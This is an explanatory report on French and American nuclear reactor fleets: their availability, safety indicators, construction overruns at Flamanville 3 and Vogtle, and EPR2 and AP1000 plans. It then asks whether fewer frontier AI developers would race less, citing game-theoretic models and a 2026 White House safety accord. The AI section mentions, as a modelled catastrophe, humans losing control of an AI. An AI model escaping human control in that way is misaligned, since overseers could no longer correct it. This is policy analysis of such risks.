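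Most of the real difference came from planned shutdowns. A 55-day shutdown every 13 months takes up about 14 per cent of a reactor's time, and a 37-day shutdown every 20 months takes up about 6 per cent. Only part of this gap was a difference in skill, because the time between refuellings depends on how the operator manages its fuel, and EDF also had to fit in its ten-yearly pressure tests.

EDF also had less to gain from closing the gap, because the limited capacity of power lines to neighbouring countries would have kept it from selling all the extra output. Its plants were still slightly cheaper to run. In 2002, fuel, operation and maintenance cost 1.4 US cents per kilowatt-hour in France and 1.6 in the United States.

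EDF planned to cut 15 days from the average shutdown and lengthen the time between refuellings to 16 months, which it expected to raise availability to 86.4 per cent by 2012. Instead, availability fell, averaging 74 per cent between 2014 and 2024. Even if EDF had sold everything its reactors could produce at that level, the French fleet would have remained far behind the American one, so varying output with demand no longer explains most of the gap.

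EDF's output in 2025 implies a capacity factor of about 70 per cent, up from about 52 per cent in 2022. The American figure has stayed around 90 per cent or a little higher.

### How the American fleet caught up

American reactors produced an average of 61 per cent of their design capacity in the 1970s and 92 per cent in the 2000s (Davis and Wolfram, 2011, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). The later figure is slightly inflated because owners had modified some reactors to produce more than their original design capacity, but most of the gain came from running the reactors for more of the year.

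Shorter shutdowns accounted for much of the difference. Stricker reported that the average shutdown fell from 105 days in 1990 to 37 in 2001. Utilities organised the work better and moved an estimated 40 per cent of maintenance to when the reactor was running.

They did this without making their plants more alike. About a third of American reactors were boiling water reactors, and these performed as well as the pressurized water reactors. Stricker took this as a sign that performance had come to depend more on management than on design. American companies standardized the way they worked. Exelon, which runs reactors of both types, used the same methods at all its plants for shutdowns, training, operating procedures and several other tasks. Groups of specialists from its plants worked out the methods, and headquarters approved them. Between 1995 and the early 2000s, the industry's trade association,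 the Nuclear Energy Institute, also carried out 25 studies comparing practices across companies.

This resembles the low-cost option that the Office of Technology Assessment had recommended to Congress in 1981, which was to standardize procedures and training but not hardware. Lester and McCabe may well have been right that varied designs had held American operators back, but the operators overcame most of that disadvantage with the same reactors.

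### Sales, mergers and incentives

The number of American operating companies fell from 54 in 1989 to 24 in 2001, and this concentration may have contributed to the improvement. But many reactors changed ownership in a way that gave their owners a new reason to keep them running, which could also explain it.

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all the commercial American reactors. State regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs and a return on its investment. If a reactor stood idle, the utility burned more coal or gas, and customers usually paid the difference. Several states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and 48 of the 103 reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Each extra hour of operation at a typical two-reactor plant earned these companies about $120,000, almost all of it profit.

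Davis and Wolfram used this change to test what had improved performance. They collected monthly output for 103 reactors from 1970 to 2009, more than 36,000 observations, and estimated an equation that in simplified form is:

output = b × sold + age + reactor effect + month effect + error

Output is a percentage of the reactor's design capacity, and "sold" is 1 after the sale and 0 before it. The reactor effect removes lasting differences between plants, such as their design. The month effect removes industry-wide changes, including improvements that every owner made. The coefficient b then measures how much more the sold reactors improved than the others.

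Reactors that were sold gained about 10 percentage points, and the gain was similar for both reactor types and all four vendors. A later study, *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019), also found that sold reactors produced more.

It is unlikely that much of the estimated gain came from buyers picking the reactors that were easiest to improve, because in almost every state either all the reactors were sold or none were. A better reason to doubt the effect of the sales is that several of the sold reactors had been shut for more than a year in the late 1990s and would probably have recovered under any owner. When Davis and Wolfram allowed for those shutdowns, the estimated gain got somewhat smaller but was still large.

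They separately measured the effect of concentration among operators by counting how many other reactors each reactor's operator ran. Each additional reactor was associated with a 0.48-point rise in output, but in the main regression this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It was larger and statistically significant among reactors that had never been sold, so belonging to a larger fleet probably had some benefit.

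But it was a small part of the improvement. The average reactor shared its operator with fewer than three others before the sales and more than six by 2009. At 0.48 points for each additional reactor, that increase would have raised output by only about a point and a half. The timing also suggests that mergers were not the main cause. By 2000, when the wave of sales had barely begun, the reactors that were never sold were already producing 87 per cent of their design capacity. Most of the progress had been made by dozens of separate companies that had shared experience through INPO for two decades.

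The benefit of a larger fleet was about the same whether or not the operator's other reactors were of the same type or from the same vendor. This does not necessarily contradict Lester and McCabe's finding that design mattered. Two Westinghouse reactors can be in very different plants, so sharing a vendor is a poor substitute for belonging to the same French series. The estimates, which were imprecise, suggest that large operators gained from better general management but do not rule out an additional gain from identical plants.

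In 2005 Exelon told New Jersey regulators that its methods were hard to copy, because nobody could learn to run a nuclear plant just by reading procedures, any more than a person could become a great baseball player by reading about hitting. Exelon was seeking approval for a merger, so it had reason to say that only ownership would spread its skills. The sold reactors kept improving during the 2000s while the others stayed almost level. That is consistent with Exelon's claim, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the other owners had less to gain from improving.

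A merger also doesn't automatically make staff at different plants learn from each other. FirstEnergy formed in 1997 by combining utilities that ran four reactors at three sites. In 2004, two years after contractors found the hole in the vessel head at Davis-Besse, the executive in charge of its nuclear business said that the three plants had each been doing their own thing. By then the company had introduced a daily call between the plants to discuss problems, and managers travelled between them.

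### What the safety indicators show

When the sales began, some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no sign of this. She compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales, as Davis and Wolfram had done for output. Sold reactors had fewer unplanned changes in power caused by malfunctions, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation.

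Because such events are rare, the size of each effect is uncertain. Hausman suggests that the owners took more care because a safety problem could shut a plant for months and cost them its profits. This incentive works only if the regulator is willing to close unsafe plants. An owner who expects to retire a plant soon also has less reason to repair it. Her results are good evidence that safety and output can improve together under a strong regulator, but they compare American owners with one another, not with EDF.

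An indicator that separates the two national fleets is much harder to find. One candidate is the number of automatic shutdowns, or scrams, in which the protection system drives the control rods into the core within moments. American reactors had 831 scrams between 1999 and 2009, or 0.73 per reactor per year. Davis and Wolfram found fewer at sold reactors, though the difference was not quite statistically significant, and they could rule out an increase of more than 5 per cent. A scram means that something went wrong but that the protection system worked. French reactors change their output more often, which may create more occasions for a scram without making a serious accident more likely.

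Lost output is a worse guide to safety. EDF's unplanned losses were two and a half times the American level in the early 2000s, but a cautious operator loses output whenever it stops a reactor to look for a fault. EDF did very badly by this measure in 2022, when it was stopping reactors to check their pipes for cracks.

Workers' radiation exposure is easier to compare, and Stricker reported large reductions in both countries. The American fleet seemed to be improving faster on ordinary workplace accidents. Neither measure is a good guide to the risk of core damage, because a plant can protect its workers well and still have an undetected crack.

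Operators also have to report safety events to the regulator, but the totals depend on how willing they are to report. Bizet (2017) studied significant safety events at French plants and found that local monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules more closely without changing how much care they took over safety. A plant with more reported events may therefore just be reporting more fully. Standardization also makes events harder to count. In 1991, EDF found the weld fault from Belleville at 14 of its large reactors, which an analyst could reasonably count as one event or as fourteen.

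Accident precursors are more informative. These are events that could have led to core damage if something else had also failed, such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 and the corroded vessel head there in 2002. Analysts estimate how likely core damage was in each case, so a near miss counts for more than a minor fault. To compare France with the United States, they would have to use the same methods and thresholds for both fleets, and the estimates would still depend on models of how each plant fails.

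None of these indicators provides good evidence that one fleet has been safer than the other.

### Why counting accidents does not help

Accident counts are weak evidence of which fleet learned faster, because severe accidents are so rare. The United States had Three Mile Island, and none of the 58 French reactors has had an accident that severely damaged its core, but this difference could easily be chance.

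Suppose that both fleets have the same risk, one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The French fleet has run for roughly 2,000 reactor-years and the American one for at least 4,000. The expected number of accidents is the rate multiplied by the reactor-years:

2,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.2

4,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.4

If accidents are independent, the chance of none is e to the power of minus the expected number. The table gives the chance of each outcome.

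| | 2,000 reactor-years | 4,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accidents | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of none | 82% | 67% |
| Chance of exactly one | 16% | 27% |
| Chance of two or more | 2% | 6% |

Two equally safe fleets would therefore quite often have one accident in the larger and none in the smaller. Even if the true risk in both countries were one accident per 4,000 reactor-years, the rate observed in America, France would still have had a 61 per cent chance of having no accident.

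The accident records are consistent with the French fleet being several times safer than the American one, or several times more dangerous. With no accidents in 2,000 reactor-years, the usual 95 per cent limit excludes only a French rate above about one in 670 reactor-years, which is 15 times the rate assumed here. One accident in 4,000 reactor-years is compatible with an American rate anywhere between about one in 720 and one in 160,000.

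Waiting for more data would not solve the problem. Suppose one fleet has an accident every 10,000 reactor-years and another of equal size has one every 5,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 70 accidents in total, which means more than 200,000 reactor-years in each fleet. A fleet of 100 reactors would take over 2,000 years to accumulate that many.

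The calculation also treats every reactor-year as an independent trial, which is least accurate for a standardized fleet. If 28 reactors share a flaw that matters only under unusual conditions, they may all run safely for decades because those conditions have not yet occurred. Their record is then weaker evidence of safety than the same number of reactor-years from a fleet of different designs.

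## After the series ended: N4, Flamanville 3 and Vogtle

People who build reactors, unlike those who run them, get practice only while someone is ordering new ones. EDF finished the last of its 58 reactors in 1999 and did not start another in France until 2007. American utilities went much longer without starting one. Each country then resumed building with a new design, so their projects show what happens to construction skills when orders stop, and whether one large state company keeps those skills better than many private ones.

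### The N4: a new design from experienced builders

The N4 shows the effect of a new design without a gap in orders. EDF started construction of the first N4 at Chooz in January 1984, while crews were still building the earlier series. Grubler found that the reasons for leaving the Westinghouse design were mainly industrial.

The N4's most ambitious new feature was a computerized control room, where the crew would work at screens instead of walls of dials and switches. The first control system proved too complex to finish, so EDF dropped it around 1990, about six years into construction of the first reactor, Chooz B1, and had to fit another. Chooz B1 did not supply the grid until August 1996.

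Another problem appeared in May 1998 at Civaux 1, about five months after it was first connected to the grid. A pipe bend cracked in the system that removes decay heat during shutdowns, and primary water leaked out at about 30 cubic metres an hour. Hot and cold water met at the bend, and the repeated temperature changes had fatigued the metal. EDF redesigned the pipework for the whole series. The four reactors entered commercial operation only between 2000 and 2002 (Rothwell 2024, *Can the European nuclear power industry compete*).

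The N4 had the same operator, vendor and architect-engineer as the reactors before it, so lost skills cannot explain these problems. EDF deliberately slowed the work, which accounts for some of the delay but not for the failed control system or the cracked pipe. EDF also had few chances to use what it learned from the first N4, because the series had only four reactors.

### Flamanville 3

Flamanville 3, on the Normandy coast, was the first French EPR, a reactor design that combined features of the N4 and the West German Convoy. EDF started building it in 2007 with a budget of €3.3 billion and a schedule of 54 months. None of the six earlier series had averaged less than 63 months, even when EDF was building small reactors one after another. Flamanville 3 first supplied the grid in December 2024, 17 years after construction began.

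EDF puts the construction cost of Flamanville 3 at €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, excluding interest. The Cour des comptes puts the total at €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, which includes financing costs and the reactor's first operating cycle. The court expects a return below 2 per cent, less than EDF's cost of capital.

Even EDF's lower figure is four times the original budget. That is about €8,100 per kilowatt, compared with about €2,200 in 2010 prices for the N4 reactors at Chooz. Overnight cost therefore more than tripled from one French design to the next.

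*Lessons From France's Nuclear Program*, a report by the Washington research institute ITIF, describes the causes, drawing on the audit court's review. Builders started on several parts of the plant before engineers had finished designing them, and then had to demolish and rebuild some sections. The project went through more than 7,000 design changes.

The workforce had also dispersed after Civaux. Inspectors checked 148 welds on the main secondary system, which carries steam to the turbine, and found that 33 needed repair. EDF asked to postpone repairs to eight other faulty welds on the steam pipes until after start-up, but the regulator refused. In 2019 Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, reviewed the project at the government's request. *Renouer avec l'ADN nucléaire de l'Europe* (Maisonneuve, 2025) recalls that his review stressed project management and welding.

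EDF and the reactor vendor, by then called Areva, also fought over who should pay for the overruns. EDF was its own architect-engineer at Flamanville, as it had been for the earlier fleet, although ITIF describes Areva as the construction manager. Areva did run construction of the first EPR, at Olkiluoto in Finland, under a fixed-price contract that cost it €5.5 billion. The losses ruined the company, and EDF bought its reactor business, which took back the name Framatome.

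France still had one operator and one vendor, both controlled by the state, but they quarrelled anyway. EDF and Framatome had also argued over their responsibilities in the 1970s, but a long series of orders then gave both a reason to settle. At Flamanville, the government was the obvious body to arbitrate, and the court found that French authorities had not done so effectively.

### What happened to the same designs in China

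Builders in other countries used the same designs, which helps separate the effects of an unfamiliar reactor from those of an inexperienced workforce. The table uses Rothwell's construction times, which run from first concrete to first chain reaction and so are slightly shorter than times to grid connection.

| Reactors | Number | Average time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| French 900-megawatt series | 34 | 5.4 |
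| Chinese series descended from them | 26 | 5.4 |
| French 1,300-megawatt series | 20 | 7.0 |
| French N4 | 4 | 10.4 |
| EPR in China | 2 | 8.8 |
| EPR at Olkiluoto | 1 | 16.4 |
| EPR at Flamanville | 1 | 16.8 |
| AP1000 in China | 4 | 8.8 |
| AP1000 at Vogtle | 2 | 10.1 |

China bought French 900-megawatt reactors in the 1980s and developed its own versions. In the 2010s, Chinese companies built these as fast as the French had built theirs in the 1970s and 1980s, while EDF was struggling with a single reactor. The Chinese companies could still build quickly because they had kept building.

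Despite their practice, Chinese builders were slower with two imported designs, the EPR and the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor that the United States also chose. Each took them 8.8 years. Size explains some of this. Rothwell scales construction time in proportion to a reactor's heat output, and by that measure the French 1,300-megawatt reactors were no slower to build than the smaller ones. An EPR should then take eight or nine years, as the two in China did, but an AP1000 should take only six or seven.

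This rule probably exaggerates the effect of size. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that a reactor 50 per cent larger takes only about 5 per cent longer to build. If they are right, a new design added around three years even for experienced builders. Building the EPR in Europe added almost eight more, because of inexperience and problems specific to each project.

By mid-2024 China was running 57 reactors of 13 types, from three competing state-owned developers, but all three relied on one state-owned construction company. That company always had another plant to build, so skilled crews and their suppliers could stay together even when the customer or the design changed. In France, EDF survived the gap between Civaux and Flamanville, but most of its construction workers had found other jobs.

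### Vogtle

Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia were supposed to end the American practice of building one-off plants. They use the AP1000, a standard design that Westinghouse intended to build from prefabricated modules. But construction began before the design was finished, and Westinghouse had to change it again after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. That year, the owners of two more AP1000s at the Summer site in South Carolina abandoned them after four years of work. Rothwell partly blames that project's supply chain, which stretched from Korea and Japan to Italy and Brazil.

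The two Vogtle reactors cost about $35 billion in all, compared with an early estimate of about $14 billion. The second was no quicker to build than the first. Unit 3 took 121 months from first concrete to grid connection (March 2013 to the end of March 2023), and Unit 4 took 123 months (November 2013 to March 2024).

Unit 4 cost less than Unit 3, by 20 to 30 per cent according to American energy officials. That is far more than the 8 per cent saving estimated from French and American records for a second identical reactor. Much of it was probably a one-time gain, because building Unit 3 exposed faults in an unfinished design that the builders could then avoid at Unit 4. A third reactor would have shown how much of the improvement lasted, but nobody had ordered one.

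Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, blames Vogtle's overruns on bad planning, supply problems and the Covid pandemic, and considers the design itself sound (McDermott and Daly 2026, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*). China's completion of four AP1000s partly supports him. But those reactors also took a long time to build by Chinese standards, so the pandemic and American management cannot be the whole explanation.

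### EDF's next series

EDF now plans to build six EPR2 reactors, a simplified version of the EPR, in pairs at Penly, Gravelines and Bugey. It intends to freeze the design at the start of the series, as it did in the 1970s. Engineers have cut the number of piping component types from 437 to 256 and the number of door types from 294 to 89. They have also removed one of the EPR's four emergency cooling systems and replaced its double containment wall with a single one.

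These changes may make the reactor easier to build, but they mean that EDF is again starting with a new design. In 2021 the regulator objected to EDF's plan to assume that the main pipes would be too well made to break, the same assumption that had made the faulty welds at Flamanville so troublesome. The regulator required extra walls and restraints in case a pipe failed.

EDF's estimates depend heavily on learning from the first pair. The table gives the figures that ITIF reports, in billions of euros at 2020 prices.

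| | 2022 estimate | 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the series | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| Penly | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| Gravelines | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| Bugey | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| Total | 51.8 | 67.3 |

EDF estimated in 2022 that Gravelines would cost 7 per cent less than Penly. In 2023 it put the difference at 23 per cent, because it had raised its estimate for Penly much more than for the later sites. The learning rate from the French and American records would make Gravelines about 11 per cent cheaper than Penly, and Bugey another 6 per cent cheaper. At that rate the six reactors would cost about €73 billion, some €6 billion more than EDF estimated in 2023.

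Penly may have enough first-time costs to justify a larger drop, as Vogtle 3 did. But EDF plans to start each pair only about 18 months after the last, so crews at Gravelines could learn from Penly's early construction but not from testing or running a finished EPR2. EDF took the same risk in 1974, although the reactors it ordered then closely followed an American design.

In December 2025 EDF raised its estimate to €72.8 billion. The audit court's more recent figure of €84 billion, in 2025 prices, is about the same after adjusting for inflation, according to World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (2026). The state plans to lend 60 per cent of the money on favourable terms and to top up EDF's income if electricity sells below an agreed price of at most €100 per megawatt-hour. The top-up would begin only when the first reactor starts,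 in 2038 at the earliest. The court warned that EDF would need much more funding if electricity prices stayed below €70 during construction.

By late 2026 EDF had started preparing the Penly site and had permission to begin at Gravelines, but had not poured any concrete. The World Nuclear Association's *France* (2026) puts the first pour at around 2029. EDF hoped to make its final investment decision before the end of 2026. Deye's *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie* (2026) reports that a review by Hervé Guillou, a former head of the shipbuilder Naval Group, found the programme broadly on track.

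The European Commission still had to approve the state's support and had opened an in-depth investigation in April. *Les négos sous tension d'EDF avec Bruxelles sur le financement des EPR2* (La Lettre, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted EDF to sell part of the new reactors' output to other companies. A single operator that relies on public money therefore has to show that it will not use the money to shut out competitors.

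### Ten reactors for several American owners

The American government is trying to get one reactor design built repeatedly without a national operator. The Department of Energy's conditional loans of $17.5 billion for AP1000 parts would support pairs of reactors at up to five sites. Westinghouse would own each pair jointly with a utility or energy company, and each partner would have to commit $500 million first, according to World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026). Westinghouse signed letters of intent with seven possible partners.

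Ownership would remain scattered. *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors* (Walton, 2026) names five utilities that analysts thought likely to benefit, including Dominion, DTE and Entergy. Westinghouse's stake in every project would give one company a reason to carry lessons from site to site, which the vendors of the 1970s lacked. In October 2026, the NRC renewed the AP1000's certification and updated it with lessons learned (*NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification*, POWER Magazine, 2026).

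ITIF doubts that separate owners can sustain a series. EDF can spread the high cost of its first reactor over the cheaper ones that follow, but an American utility pays for the specific reactor it buys. Each utility therefore has a reason to let another go first. The federal loans reduce the risk of going first, but they cover only parts, not construction. They also do not determine who would pay if the first plant ran over budget.

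The builders matter as much as the owners. In the French and American records, costs fell only when the same architect-engineer repeated the same model, and ITIF expects that each new American plant could have a different construction team. If five teams built ten AP1000s, each team would get only one repeat. *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky* (Patel, 2026) describes a proposal for up to six AP1000s on one site, which would let a single team repeat its work, much as EDF's crews did.

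The government has also begun to mix designs again. In October it outlined a $120 billion agreement with South Korea for eight reactors, six AP1000s and two Korean APR1400s. World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) reports that nobody had yet named the sites. The Korean design would bring in a supplier with recent building experience, but with only two reactors there would be little chance to learn from repetition.

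### One champion or several companies

France has responded to Flamanville by concentrating more responsibility in EDF. The company now owns 80.5 per cent of Framatome, and together they own Edvance, which designs and builds the part of the plant around the reactor. ITIF sees advantages in having one company that is clearly answerable for the programme, can promise work on six reactors to its suppliers, and no longer has to dispute costs with a separate vendor.

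Cécile Maisonneuve of Ifri, a French institute of international relations, thinks France is asking too much of one company. EDF is to design, build, own and run the EPR2s while extending the life of its old reactors, developing a small reactor, selling reactors abroad and paying for much of a new fuel-recycling programme. EDF's former chief executive estimated that it needs to invest about €25 billion a year. Maisonneuve argues that running and building reactors require different skills. She wants EDF to concentrate on producing cheap electricity and to build reactors with partners who work only on the project.

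Maisonneuve worked at Areva from 2007 to 2012, so she may be inclined to favour a stronger role for the vendor. Dividing the work at Flamanville had also caused problems. Her argument about overload is more convincing. A generic defect like the corrosion of 2021 could divert money and engineers from new construction just when EDF needs both.

She also favours standard designs and long runs, but wants the orders to come from across Europe rather than only from France, and wants different reactors to compete. In the 2010s, Areva and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries jointly developed a 1,000-megawatt reactor for countries whose grids could not take an EPR. Such partnerships share the cost of a design and give customers a choice, but they could also divide orders among too many models, as happened in the United States.

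ITIF has a related worry about committing to one design too early. France is betting that the EPR2 is good enough to repeat, and EDF has already abandoned an innovative small reactor for a simpler one based on proven technology. ITIF thinks small-reactor firms have more room to compete in the United States because no company dominates there. If the EPR2 goes badly, France will have no other large reactor ready to build.

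## Would fewer frontier AI developers race less?

France gave all its reactors to one company to get them built quickly. Many people who favour fewer frontier AI developers hope that having fewer would slow development. They think developers are racing, with each going faster than it otherwise would because a rival might finish first. Concentration can speed up reactor construction and still slow AI development, because the incentives differ. No French competitor could take EDF's customers by finishing a reactor first, and a reactor that started a year late still sold its electricity. An AI developer that finishes second may lose much of the market.

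### How many developers there are

In September 2026, five American developers of frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a safety agreement at the White House. The sector looks less concentrated by market share than that short list suggests. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the sum of squared shares, the index used earlier for reactor fleets, at each stage of the AI supply chain. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when this index exceeds 0.18.

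| Market | Index | Equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 0.12 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory chips | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 1.00 | 1 |

The American reactor vendors of 1980 scored 0.29, much more concentrated than today's model providers. But the figure for models is based on customers' usage of about a dozen providers, while a race depends on how many companies could plausibly come first. Some providers with many customers may be well behind the leaders. Forecasters who model the race often assume about three leading companies.

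An American limit on the number of developers would not apply to Chinese companies, which are also in the race. The chip supply chain offers more leverage over foreign developers because so few companies control its key stages. Akimitsu points out that American antitrust law does not reach most of these companies, so governments rely on export controls and industrial policy.

### Why more rivals might mean more haste

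*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of being first but leaves less for preventing a catastrophe that would hurt every firm. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

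If there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this is because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and try to win.

This threshold also determines whether extra resources help. With few firms, giving each more money or computing power brings AGI sooner but also makes it safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. The same increase makes AGI more dangerous when there are many firms. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. France did much the same when it settled on Framatome and gave the company a bulk order, although France's aim was to build faster.

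*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race, in which three labs go from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of a catastrophe such as losing control of an AI. If a common rule set one pace for all three, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 per cent.

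The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to making models more capable, then calculated how much a head start would have to matter for three labs to choose that share. Being a year ahead would have to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The model therefore cannot show how fast real labs are racing, but it can show how their pace might change with the number of labs.

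### The race with two labs and with four

A lab in Gan's model agrees to one more month of delay only if the safety benefit is large enough. The required benefit is:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × Π / (Π + N × B)

Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent, which reflects how much a lab prefers earlier rewards. Π is the winner's prize, and B is what each lab is worth even if it loses. Gan assumes Π is three times B. κ, fitted at 7.5 per cent, measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds.

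For two labs, the hurdle is:

2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 1 × 3/5 = 5.0%

For four labs, it is:

4 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 3 × 3/7 ≈ 10.6%

More labs raise the hurdle because each lab causes a smaller share of the total risk, and therefore ignores more of the harm from its own speed, and because each has more rivals to take the prize from. With one lab, the formula reduces to r, the same hurdle as under a common rule.

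| Labs | Hurdle | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Going from four labs to two lowers the risk by 28 percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 47. By this estimate, having few developers is much less safe than having one. The value of a head start also matters. If it were halved, three labs would take 29 months and the risk would be 49 per cent, slightly better than with two labs at the original value.

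The model's extreme cases are not realistic. In one, four labs spend 95 per cent of their computing power on capability research and the other 5 on safety. That leaves nothing for customers, which is possible only because the model omits the revenue that real companies need. In the other, the common rule almost stops capability research for years while computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47 per cent.

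Gan also gives every lab the same computing power regardless of the number of labs, so the single lab has no more than each of the four. A real merger would pool their computers. In the model, quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of progress, so a merged lab would have to sharply cut the share it uses for research to keep to the old pace.

The results also depend on how dangerous AI is. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent risk at full speed, the common rule lowers that risk to about 4 per cent, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though these do not assume such fast development. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, three labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize for being first.

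### A model in which more rivals help

Polborn, one of the three economists behind *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, had earlier reached a different conclusion about adding rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any developer goes past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The incentive to loosen restrictions a little further is:

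pressure = α × v × (N − 1) / (N × (N + v))

Here v is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how decisive a small advantage is. If developers value winning at a tenth of that loss (v = 0.1), the pressure is about 0.024α with two developers and 0.018α with four, almost a quarter less. With more rivals, a small step is less likely to decide who wins, but the developer who takes it still faces all the extra danger.

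This result reverses when v is above 2, meaning that developers value winning at more than twice the loss from a catastrophe. The pressure is then greater with four developers than with two. Few people would admit to this preference, but a developer who thinks a catastrophe is impossible might behave as if they had it.

The main disagreement with Gan is over how much of the danger each lab takes into account. Gan's basic version divides a fixed risk among the labs, so each lab has less reason to care as their number grows. In another version, each lab adds the same risk regardless of how many others there are. The hurdle is then 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four, so a fourth lab makes the others slightly less hasty. Total risk still rises because more labs are doing dangerous work.

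In all the formulas, the largest single increase in pressure comes from going from one developer to two. They give much weaker support for reducing five developers to three, which would be a more likely result of ordinary mergers.

### Similar technology and early release

Besides rushing its research, a developer can release a finished system too soon. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each release a possibly unsafe product now or test it first and decide later. An early release wins a larger share of the market and shows everyone whether the product is safe. If the product is unsafe, the firm can withdraw it, but only after it has done some harm.

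Firms are more tempted to release early when they use similar technology. A head start is valuable only if the rival's product would also have turned out to be safe, because an unsafe product would not have competed. If one firm's product is safe, a rival's similar product probably is too.

Similarity can also make firms wait. When their products are nearly the same, each firm can learn almost everything it needs to know from the other's release, so each may prefer that the other take the risk. This is more likely when private tests are unreliable. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the usual result changes from releasing too early to waiting too long for a rival to go first, and finally to neither firm releasing.

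A merger would end competition between the merging firms, but going from five developers to three would not make the remaining systems less alike. Choi and colleagues instead suggest making developers liable for more of the harm they cause, reducing the advantage of going first, and encouraging more varied technology. France had good reasons to want similar reactors, but similarity between AI systems could make premature releases more likely in a race.

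### Can rivals agree to slow down?

If rivals could agree on a pace, there would be less need to reduce their number. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of the race to AGI, gives little hope of restraint. In the model, every competitor faces the same risk of catastrophe, so the risk cancels out of their calculations and a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic. In their model, two firms can watch each other, pause and speed up again. If the shared danger is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and each firm can hold back in its own interest. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most capable systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger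 lead before its rival reacts. Having fewer developers might make restraint easier because there would be fewer companies to watch, but inspectors could provide the same information.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord does not set a pace for AI development, has no penalties and leaves open whether its steps should become law. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start".

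Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The accord's audits could lead labs to do more safety work, but in the model the labs use some of the added safety to go faster. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, while a common rule with the same safety share would cut it to 4 per cent. A promise by one lab would also achieve little, since the risk would fall only to 57 per cent if one of three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule.

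The accord could still make a later agreement easier, since its controls include monitoring what the models can do. But it does not require companies to publish the results, so rivals may not learn enough to trust one another.

An agreement among the largest companies could also reduce competition in ways that have little to do with safety. Critics of slowing development warn that government intervention may mainly protect established firms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the White House met the leading companies in August to discuss rules for frontier models, smaller labs were unhappy that the rules were private.

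### The case for and against one Western project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought expects that merging all Western work on AGI into a single project would reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow companies without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine one another's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

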